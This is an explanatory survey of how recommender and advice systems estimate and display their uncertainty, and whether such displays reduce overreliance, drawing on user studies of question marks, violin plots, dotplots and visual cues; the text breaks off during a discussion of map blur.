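# Uncertainty displays and bias alerts in recommender systems: do they reduce blind trust?

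## What recommenders output and what counts as blind trust

A recommender system is software that chooses which of many options to show a person. The term covers two kinds of product. Item recommenders select or rank things, such as the suggested clips beside a YouTube video or the results on a search page. Advice systems suggest an answer or a decision, which a person may accept or reject. For example, a symptom checker might suggest influenza after a person lists their symptoms.

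Both sorts make mistakes, and their good and bad outputs usually look alike on the screen. Designers have tried two remedies. An uncertainty display is any number, graphic, colour or wording that shows the user the system's uncertainty about an output. A bias alert is a warning, attached to an output, that a known bias of the system is probably affecting it. Designers hope that both will lead people to stop following bad outputs while still following good ones. Testing this requires a clear definition of what a recommender outputs and what counts as blind trust.

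### Predictions, confidence and uncertainty

A prediction and the confidence behind it are separate quantities. Shani, Rokach and colleagues (2013) illustrate this with film ratings in *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations*. A system may predict that a user will give one film three stars, with 99% confidence, and another five stars, with 10% confidence. If the system sorts by predicted rating, the five-star film ranks first, although that prediction is probably wrong. Average error is also different from confidence, because an average miss of half a star describes accuracy over all films and is little guide to the accuracy of the prediction on the screen.

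A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that a particular output is right. It helps only so far as it has good calibration, meaning that outputs with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. (Some writers also use "confidence" for the user's trust in the system. Here it always means the system's estimate.)

An item recommender with a fixed-length list fills a ten-item page with ten suggestions, even when the data support only four of them well. It could leave out the weak ones, but Shani and colleagues point out that users who see a very short or empty list may suspect a malfunction and trust the system less. Showing the confidence beside each item lets users set their own threshold.

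Low confidence can come from two kinds of uncertainty, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the standard account of them in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as with a coin toss, where even the best model can give only probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would put the odds at fifty-fifty, as for the coin, but could look up the answer in a dictionary. A single probability therefore doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% on the basis of hardly any data.

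Item recommenders face both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) notes that people give inconsistent ratings when asked about the same films at different times. This aleatoric uncertainty limits how closely any system can predict their ratings. Epistemic uncertainty arises in the "cold start", when a new user or item has little or no history. *Harnessing Light for Cold-Start Recommendations* (2025) uses estimates of epistemic uncertainty to improve recommendations in such cases.

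More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition contradicts the measure the field normally uses. In Young's construction, the measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of further data from the same source reduces it. One observation from elsewhere removes it entirely. As a rough analogy, a few ratings from children would reveal something about what children like, while a million more from adults may reveal nothing.

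### Biased systems and biased users

"Bias" can describe either the system or the person using it. A system's bias is a systematic slant in its outputs, often inherited from its training data. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a disease-screening tool trained on records from a dengue outbreak. Because dengue was unusually common in those records, the tool may later diagnose it too often, and colds and influenza too rarely.

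A cognitive bias is a systematic error in a person's reasoning. One example is base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The following arithmetic surprises even physicians. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. The mammograms will flag 8 of the 10 women with cancer and 99 of the 990 without, so a woman with a positive result has only about a 7% chance of having the disease.

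Bias in the system and bias in the user can reinforce each other. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue, using one version of the tool with balanced training data and one with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the advice, and it compounded their neglect of base rates. The study was small and used synthetic patients, but it suggests why correcting only the system or only the user may not be enough. Designers have written warnings about both kinds of bias, but the term "bias alert" covers only warnings about the system.

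Automation bias is a cognitive bias in which people favour an automated recommendation over their own judgement, even when they have better information that contradicts it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish two kinds of error it produces. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong suggestion without checking it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert.

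The effect can be large. In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which established the product's credibility; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. Training in AI does not guarantee protection either. NEJM Clinician describes a more recent randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version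 contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure. People reject a system's output even though it would have served them better than their own judgement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, summarise the classic experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people stopped using a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even when they knew that human forecasters did worse. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts made them much more willing to use it, although their adjustments made the results worse.

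In recent meta-analyses, aversion appears milder and more conditional than in those experiments. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.21), with large differences between domains. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. A warning that makes everyone more cautious will therefore help where users lean towards automation bias but do harm where they already reject too much advice.

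### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. Most of this literature follows Lee and See in defining it as a belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the user's behaviour in response to an output, and researchers usually measure it by whether the user followed the output.

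Trust and reliance can easily differ. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about their willingness to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), and accounted for about 18% of the variation. A drop in a trust score is therefore weak evidence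 that behaviour has changed.

Whether users' behaviour has improved depends on whether the output they followed or rejected was right. Appropriate reliance means following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance, which is what people usually mean by blind trust, is following a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

Counting how often people end up in agreement with the system cannot separate these, since a user may agree with a right output simply because they had already thought of it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a two-step procedure. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Four outcomes are informative:

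| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

These give the two standard ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user kept the first answer. Both range from 0 to 1, and a user who always told right advice from wrong would score 1 on each. The ratios leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

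In their own experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using advice designed to be right half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Participants mostly stuck to their first answers, so their main problem was underreliance. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR hardly changed.

Later experiments had less favorable results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations by example raised RAIR and lowered RSR, meaning that people became more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance overall by two to four percentage points, but participants did not become measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice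 about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%).

Researchers do not yet agree on which measures of reliance to report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that had at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users changed their answer, but neither measure shows whether users were right to do so.

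Most of this work also uses tasks with a fixed right answer, such as judging whether a hotel review is fake. These tasks suit advice systems better than item recommenders, because a film recommendation is right only if the viewer likes the film. An experimenter may have to use a proxy for that, like the viewer's rating afterwards.

### Why less trust is not enough

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 90% of each group, or 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones. Suppose one display makes the user warier of all recommendations, so that acceptance falls to 70% for both groups, while another lowers acceptance of only the wrong ones, to 40%.

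| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct decisions, if there are only two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Warier across the board | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Warier of wrong ones only | 72 | 8 | 84 |

General wariness prevents 4 wrong acceptances and throws away 16 right recommendations. The selective display prevents 10 and throws away none.

The last column applies to binary choices, where rejecting a wrong suggestion means choosing the right answer. For a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong, Schoeffer and colleagues show that expected accuracy is A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p), where A is the share of advice the user follows and p is the system's accuracy. With p at 0.8, following all the advice gives 80 correct decisions in 100, following 90% gives 74, and following 70% gives 62. Only the user with the selective display does better than the system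 alone.

General wariness can still be worthwhile when accepting a wrong recommendation does enough damage. In this example, it must do more than four times the damage of losing a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but hard to believe for a film. This threshold rises as systems improve. At 95% accuracy, the same indiscriminate caution leads users to reject 19 right recommendations for every wrong one.

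Both displays reduce overreliance, and both might well lower the user's score on a trust questionnaire. Total acceptance falls from 90 to 70 with the indiscriminate display but only from 90 to 80 with the selective one, so an experimenter who measured only total acceptance would wrongly conclude that the indiscriminate display is more effective.

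## How a recommender estimates its own uncertainty

A recommender typically starts from a record of which users rated, bought or clicked on which items. It may use this record to estimate the rating a user would give an item (rating prediction) or to choose the n items to show (top-n recommendation). Many systems choose the items with the highest predicted ratings. Researchers designed most uncertainty estimators for rating prediction, although users usually see a list.

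### Counts, neighbours and conditional probabilities

The simplest estimator counts each item's ratings and treats items with few ratings as uncertain. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, used such a count in 2003 to mark some suggestions as risky. Coscrato and Bridge (2023), in *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*, point out several weaknesses. The count is the same for every user, and it doesn't change when developers replace the prediction model with a better or worse one. A new film by a famous director may be a safe suggestion despite having few ratings. A system that drops items with low counts will also recommend mostly popular ones.

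The standard deviation of the ratings measures how much the raters disagreed, which a count of ratings does not. Suppose a system predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of the five users with the most similar tastes, called neighbours. The prediction is 4 stars whether the neighbours all gave the film 4 or gave it 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1, but the standard deviation is zero in the first case and about 1.5 stars in the second. This measure is unreliable when there are few neighbours, who may agree by chance, or when even the nearest ones have quite different tastes from the user. Some systems therefore use the neighbours' average similarity to the user as a measure of confidence.

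A system that records only views or purchases has no ratings to compare. It can still estimate how likely a user is to want item j after viewing item i:

pr(j|i) = count(i, j) / count(i)

Here count(i) is the number of users who viewed i, and count(i, j) is the number who viewed both. If 1,000 people read a news story and 300 of them also read a story about an election, the election story gets a score of 0.3. Shani and colleagues interpret this score as the system's confidence that a reader of i will also view j. The score would also be 0.3 if 3 out of 10 readers had read both. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could shift the estimate, is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 readers and 14 with 10. The score reflects aleatoric uncertainty but leaves out the epistemic uncertainty that comes from having little data. It also doesn't account for anything else the user has read.

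### Predicting a whole distribution of ratings

Matrix factorisation, a standard technique for rating prediction, gives each user and each item a list of numbers called an embedding. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's list and the item's list entry by entry and adds the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. The output is a single rating, with no indication of uncertainty. Distribution-based models instead output a probability for each possible rating, or a probability curve over the whole scale, and the spread is the uncertainty estimate.

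OrdRec, from 2011, computes a preference score for each user and item, then compares it with thresholds to estimate the probability of each star rating. It learns separate thresholds for each user to allow for people who give five stars freely. Coscrato and Bridge point out that the model can predict an average close to five stars only by putting nearly all the probability on five, so the spread of probability across ratings is always small for such items. Most recommended items have high predicted ratings, so nearly all of them look certain.

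Confidence-aware probabilistic matrix factorisation (CPMF), from 2018, predicts a bell curve whose variance is a number for the user multiplied by a number for the item. In *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions* (2023), Knyazev and Oosterhuis object that a bell curve is symmetrical and gives some probability to impossible ratings, such as six stars out of five. Multiplying the two numbers also cannot capture uncertainty specific to one pairing of user and item.

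Their alternative uses the beta distribution, which covers only the range from 0 to 1 and can lean to either side. It works in four steps:

1. The angle between the user's embedding U and the item's embedding V gives the mean, μ = ½ + ½ cos(U, V).
2. The length of their sum gives the confidence, ν = ‖U + V‖.
3. These give the two parameters of the beta distribution, α = μν and β = (1 − μ)ν. The model then adds learned corrections, for example for users who rate everything highly.
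4. The model stretches the distribution over the rating scale and cuts it into one bin per rating. The area in each bin is the probability of that rating.

Without the corrections, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), so a higher ν gives a narrower distribution. A mean of 0.8 corresponds to 4.1 stars on MovieLens's scale of 0.5 to 5. At that mean, the standard deviation is about 0.8 stars when ν = 4 and about 0.3 stars when ν = 39.

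On ten million MovieLens ratings, the variance predicted by the best version of learned beta distributions correlated with the size of the errors at r = 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the best version of OrdRec and 0.08 for CPMF. The predicted ratings were about as accurate as those of the other models. Knyazev and Oosterhuis also simulated a notification service that picks 1,000 users and recommends one film to each. With learned beta distributions, 94.9% of these users received a film they had rated at least 4.5 stars, compared with 88.9% with ordinary matrix factorisation.

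A later comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Distribution-based Recommender Systems* (Pires, da Silva and Durão, September 2026), tested six distribution-based models on three datasets, with much less favourable results. The confidence of learned beta distributions had almost no correlation with error on Amazon film reviews or on a smaller MovieLens set (r = 0.01 on both). On a set of joke ratings, higher confidence was weakly correlated with lower error (r = −0.15). Training may have failed in these runs, because the predicted ratings bunched tightly around the average, but an estimator this hard to train is still a risky basis for an uncertainty display.

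### Disagreement within an ensemble

Developers can get an uncertainty estimate from almost any rating model by training several copies of it. The copies in such an ensemble start from different random numbers or learn from different samples of the data, and the standard deviation of their predictions is the estimate. Training five copies takes about five times as much computation as training one. Copies that learn from the same skewed data may all make the same mistake, so their agreement can be misleading. Because each copy predicts an average rating, the spread between copies also shows little of the randomness in users' own ratings.

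A more direct method is to learn from past errors. The system hides some known ratings, predicts them, and trains a second model to predict the size of its errors. Coscrato and Bridge's version, EB-Linear, predicts the error by adding one number for the user to one for the item.

### Good for ratings, bad for lists

Coscrato and Bridge compared nine uncertainty estimators on 25 million ratings from MovieLens and 100 million from Netflix. They tested the estimators on the most recent fifth of the ratings from 10,000 users. For rating prediction, uncertainty should be high where the error is large, so they measured the correlation between the two, along with several related metrics.

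For lists, they looked at the hits, which are recommended films that the user went on to rate at least four stars. One of their metrics, Uncertainty Recommendation Improvement (URI), measures how many standard deviations the uncertainty of the hits is below the average for the same list. A negative value means the hits looked less certain than the list as a whole. Each cell below gives the MovieLens result, then the Netflix result.

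| Estimator | Correlation with rating error | URI for lists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.51 / 0.67 |
| Variance of the item's ratings | 0.13 / 0.13 | −0.06 / −0.16 |
| Ensemble | 0.03 / 0.04 | −0.34 / −0.45 |
| Predicted error (EB-Linear) | 0.35 / 0.28 | −0.15 / −0.30 |
| OrdRec | 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.38 |
| CPMF | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.69 |

EB-Linear was the best of these at predicting rating errors on both datasets, but its uncertainty estimates were misleading for recommendation lists. CPMF worked well for lists, although it predicted rating errors poorly. Removing the most uncertain candidates before ranking made CPMF's lists more accurate, whereas with many other estimators it made them less accurate. Coscrato and Bridge therefore consider CPMF the most promising. The high URI for the number of ratings is somewhat suspect, because a film counts as a hit only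 if the user later rated it, and people rate popular films more often.

The estimators also differed in which predictions they rated as uncertain. On MovieLens, EB-Linear assigned higher uncertainty to films with fewer ratings (r = −0.69), as one would expect. A more complex model trained on the same recommender's errors assigned higher uncertainty to films with more ratings (r = 0.88).

Both datasets contain explicit film ratings. *Uncertainty in Recommender Systems* (Coscrato, 2024) extended the comparison to implicit feedback, such as clicks, but left user trials to future work.

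### Why top-n lists are harder

Uncertainty is hard to estimate partly because a recommendation list contains only the highest predictions out of thousands. A prediction may be that high because the user will love the film or because the model has overestimated the user's rating. Coscrato and Bridge suggest that estimators trained to minimise average error do badly on these extreme cases.

The fixed length of the list adds to the problem, because once the strong candidates run out, the system must choose among weak ones with similar scores. In rating prediction, "three stars, give or take one" is a usable answer, but a system building a list must either include an item or leave it out.

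The order of a list also depends on comparisons between items. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?*, treat each item's score as a bell curve with mean s and standard deviation σ. The probability that item i belongs above item j is then

Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two films score 4.0 and 3.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that they are in the right order is 92%. If they score 4.0 and 3.9, each with a standard deviation of only 0.2, it is 64%. The individual scores are more certain in the second case, but the order is less so.

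Li and colleagues combine these probabilities into one uncertainty value for the whole list. In synthetic data, this value had a correlation of −0.23 to −0.30 with accuracy, while the sum of the items' variances had almost none (r = 0.02 to 0.03). Across six real datasets and five recommenders, its average correlation was between −0.17 and −0.22, depending on how they estimated the variances. But for most datasets they measured accuracy over the top 1,000 items, far more than users look at.

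Some newer systems ask a large language model to rank the candidates, and detecting bad lists is difficult there too. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, rank 4,000 sets of 20 candidates. They then tested whether eight uncertainty signals could detect failures, where the top ten left out the item the user had chosen. They scored each signal by the probability that a failed list looks more uncertain than a successful one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The best signal scored 0.63 on Llama and 0.56 on Qwen.

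The best signal on Llama was the total probability the model gave to the ten listed items when asked to pick one. On Qwen, the same signal scored 0.45, worse than chance. Another method, similar to an ensemble, asked the model for five rankings and measured how much they disagreed. It scored 0.53 on Llama and 0.38 on Qwen. Using the best signal on Llama to discard the most uncertain fifth of the lists lowered the failure rate only from about 39% to 35.5%. Stronger models may do better, since nearly half of Llama's rankings only repeated or reversed the order of the candidates.

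### Calibration

All these tests ask whether uncertain outputs are wrong more often than certain ones. If users are to take a figure such as "90% sure" literally, the scores also need good calibration. (The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense, for lists that match the mix of a user's past interests.)

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the outputs:

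ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 outputs:

| Average confidence | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **0.15** |

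Accuracy rises with confidence across the bins, but the confidence scores differ from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. Even well-calibrated scores can be useless. The system got 63 of the 100 outputs right, so assigning 63% confidence to every output would bring the ECE to zero without helping users decide which ones to reject.

Pires and colleagues measured how closely recommenders' confidence matched their accuracy, using expected calibration error (ECE, where 0 is perfect), and how well it ranked their errors. They counted a predicted rating as right if it was within half a point of the true one. PRLightGCN, which represents users and items as a network, ranked its errors fairly well, with a correlation between confidence and error of −0.26 on two datasets and −0.36 on the third. But it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.36 and 0.69. OrdRec had an ECE of 0.000 on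 all three datasets, but its correlation was close to zero, apparently because its confidence hardly varied. OrdRec's confidence had been informative in Coscrato and Bridge's tests, so developers would need to check both calibration and error ranking on their own data.

Pires and colleagues also enlarged several models to test whether more capacity improves performance. The larger models were not consistently more accurate. On MovieLens, a deeper form of matrix factorisation had a typical error of 1.24 stars, compared with 0.88 for the plain form. The researchers attribute these results to sparse data and a mismatch between the assumed and actual distributions of ratings. But the models they enlarged produced no confidence scores, so the experiment does not directly show how capacity affects calibration.

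Developers can often improve calibration after training. Many recommenders rank items by scores that are not probabilities and may take any value. *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2024) converts these scores to probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to interactions held out from training. A score s becomes the probability 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), with a and b fitted separately for each user. As long as a is positive, this corrects the probabilities without changing the order of each user's items.

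A system with usable probabilities can vary the length of its recommendation list. Kweon and colleagues choose the length with the highest expected value for each user. In one of their measures, a relevant item adds value to the list and an irrelevant one subtracts the same amount, and lower positions count less. An item's expected contribution is then proportional to 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being relevant, so the system should stop adding items once p falls below one half.

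## How the form of an uncertainty display changes its effect

Designers can show a system's uncertainty as a percentage, a chart or a blurred symbol, or have a chatbot begin its answer with "I'm not sure". This choice can affect how often people follow the output, how much they trust it and whether they check it elsewhere. A form that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

### What the forms look like

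Suppose an app predicts that a bus will arrive in 10 minutes, and the possible arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Designers could show this uncertainty in any of the following ways:

| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "84% chance that the bus comes after minute 8" |
| Ordinal icons | One question mark for a fairly certain prediction, four for a doubtful one |
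| Interval | A bar from minute 6 to minute 14, covering 95% of the possible outcomes |
| Density plot | A smooth hump along the timeline, highest at minute 10 |
| Violin plot | The same hump with its mirror image below, widest where arrival is most likely |
| Cumulative plot | A rising curve whose height at each minute is the chance that the bus has come by then |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots stacked along the timeline, each standing for a 5% chance |
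| Hypothetical outcome plot | An animation of one possible arrival time after another |
| Size, colour, transparency or blur | "10 min" in smaller, paler, fainter or fuzzier type |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it looks like about 10 minutes" |
| Marked text | "The bus will come in 10 minutes", with red shading behind "10" |

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes yes-or-no outputs from those that can take a range of values. A yes-or-no output, such as a verdict that a hotel review is fake, has a single probability, which a percentage, an icon or a phrase can express. An arrival time or film rating has a distribution of possible values. Most of the charts in the table need a distribution.

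Detailed forms allow precise readings, but people often misread them. *MetaExplorer* (2023), which presents a tool for combining study results, cites earlier research that found people widely misinterpret intervals. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note that even experts misread numbers and charts, and that people often find phrases more intuitive, though less precise. Item recommenders can also use most of these forms, and Shani and colleagues compared eleven displays for such systems.

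### Question marks against violin plots

In an earlier experiment in 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared a rough uncertainty signal with a detailed one. Participants recruited online acted as graduate school admissions officers. They predicted each applicant's percentile, meaning the share of applicants with a lower chance of admission. They saw the applicant's test scores, grades, recommendation rating and research experience, and could adopt a statistical model's prediction or enter their own. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

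Each participant judged six applicants. The model's uncertainty was low for three of them and high for the other three. The same six appeared in each of five formats, but the researchers did not tell participants that the cases repeated. Two formats, a table and a set of histograms, contained no prediction. The third showed only the prediction, the fourth added a violin plot, and the fifth instead added a row of golden question marks, with more marks for more uncertainty. Beforehand, participants watched a video about the displays and had to pass a quiz. They also saw ten cases with the true results and the model's average error.

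Fifty people took part in the main experiment and 27 in a second run with different applicants. They adopted the model's prediction in these shares of trials:

| | Prediction alone | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, first group | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low uncertainty, second group | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High uncertainty, first group | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High uncertainty, second group | 38% | 44% | 30% |

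When the model's uncertainty was low, the displays raised adoption of its predictions by a statistically significant amount in both groups. The odds were 1.56 times as high with a display as without one in the first group, and 1.85 times as high in the second. When uncertainty was high, the displays had no statistically significant effect in either group, and the first group still adopted about half of the predictions.

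Zhao and colleagues chose the low-uncertainty applicants as easy cases, in which the model should predict better than a human forecaster. Adopting the model's predictions for these applicants was usually sensible, so the displays mainly reduced underreliance. To reduce blind trust, the displays would have had to lead people to reject more of the doubtful predictions, and there is little evidence from the experiment that they did.

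The question marks seemed to guide people better than the violin plots, though neither of their two advantages was significant in both groups. In the first group, people adopted more low-uncertainty predictions with question marks than with violin plots (odds ratio 1.56). In the second, they adopted fewer high-uncertainty ones (odds ratio 0.53). Participants nevertheless gave the model its highest trust ratings when it came with a violin plot, so a designer relying on those ratings would have chosen the display that seemed to guide behaviour less.

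Neither display made the final predictions significantly more accurate, although participants felt more confident in them. Participants' explanations suggest that the displays had only a minor influence on their decisions. About half of the reasons for adopting a prediction were that it looked reasonable, and 12% were that its uncertainty was low. Of the reasons for rejecting one, 63% were that it looked wrong or unrealistic, and 13% were that its uncertainty was high. The experiment did not test wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where a display that encourages adoption would do harm.

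### Counting dots

A violin plot shows the whole distribution, but readers have to compare areas by eye to estimate a probability. With a quantile dotplot, they can count dots instead. To draw one with 20 dots, software divides the distribution into 20 slices of equal probability, places a dot at the median of each, and stacks dots that fall close together.

For the bus in the example, the first four dots fall at about 6.1, 7.1, 7.7 and 8.1 minutes. A rider who plans to reach the stop at minute 8 can see that three of the 20 dots fall before then, which means a 15% chance of missing the bus. The exact figure is 16%. A rider with a plane to catch could aim for minute 6, before the first dot, and cut the risk to about 2%.

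*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such plots improve people's decisions. The researchers compared ten displays in a version of OneBusAway, a real bus-arrival app. Participants decided when to catch a bus, then a computer drew the actual arrival time at random from the forecast distribution and showed them the outcome. They could earn more money by spending less time at the stop. The researchers knew both the distribution and the payoffs, so they could calculate the best possible strategy and compare people's choices with it.

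With 50-dot plots, people's decisions had an expected payoff of 97% of the optimum, 5 percentage points more than with no uncertainty display (95% confidence interval 2 to 8). Individual participants' decisions were also more consistent. Cumulative plots did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had suspected the public would find them hard to read. Density plots, intervals and text did worse, and the results with text depended on which probability the sentence gave. For example, the chance of arrival after minute 8 is little help to someone deciding whether to leave in time for minute 6.

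Practice accounted for part of the success. With the best displays, average decision quality rose by about 5 percentage points during the experiment, as people saw the results of their choices. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, gave no feedback during the prediction task. Many real systems don't give any either, since a shopper never finds out how the products they passed over would have turned out.

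Dotplots may also need to be explained. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people who had never seen a dotplot rated it as fuzzier than a density plot. In a second pilot, which included an explanation, participants rated dotplots as more concrete.

The bus experiment provides little evidence about overreliance because it measured how well people use an accurate forecast and did not test whether they notice wrong advice. Kim and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment, in which Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) added dotplots to an AI system's house valuations. The plots made people slow down and think more analytically, which may help them catch errors. But *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* cites an experiment in which the best charts for judging the size of an effect were not necessarily the best for making a decision about it.

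### Size, colour and blur

Designers with no room for a chart can show uncertainty by changing the look of the output itself. *Trusting AI* (Reyes et al., 2025) tested three such cues with 147 people. Participants chose moves in still scenes from classic games, with predictions that supposedly came from an AI system. They chose a move after seeing a plain prediction, then chose again after seeing the same scene with uncertainty added.

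Each cue appeared in a different game. In Pac-Man, thicker arrows marked the paths a ghost was more likely to take. In a soccer game, brighter green marked the shots more likely to score. In Minesweeper, fainter squares meant less confidence about whether they hid a mine. After each choice, participants rated their trust in the AI on a ten-point scale.

| Cue | Game | Scenes | Total change in trust | Change per scene | Changed their decision |
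|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Pac-Man | 4 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 24% |
| Colour saturation | Soccer | 3 | +0.37 | +0.12 | 56% |
| Transparency | Minesweeper | 2 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 11% |

Reyes and colleagues conclude that size affected trust most, and its advantage over transparency was significant. But the evidence is weak. The published changes in trust match the study's overall average only if they are totals over all the scenes of a game, and Pac-Man's total would then cover four scenes and Minesweeper's only two. The games also differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the result.

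The reported effect size for the three cues, ω² = 0.214, would mean that the cue explained about a fifth of the variation in trust. But the accompanying test result, F(2, 438) = 4.375, gives an ω² of only about 0.015, or 1.5% of the variation. The same test result is also reported for participants' confidence in their decisions, so at least one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

Prior attitudes seemed to matter more than the cue. Showing uncertainty raised trust by an average of 0.39 points among the 43 participants with a negative view of AI and by 0.05 points among the 104 with a positive view, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51). However, a regression on the same data linked positive attitudes with gains in trust. Trust rose for 48% of all participants and fell for 52%. The researchers recorded whether people changed their moves but not whether the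 new moves were better. They had also written the "AI" predictions themselves, so the calibration of the displayed uncertainty was unknown.

Blur had a clearer effect in an experiment on maps, reported in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026). The 161 participants saw maps of the United States on topics such as crime, housing and health, with a circle on each state showing its value. One group saw sharp circles, while the other saw circles with fuzzier edges where the estimate was more uncertain. Participants then rated each map on 12 adjectives, some about accuracy ("correct", "error-free") and others about dependability ("fair", "honest").

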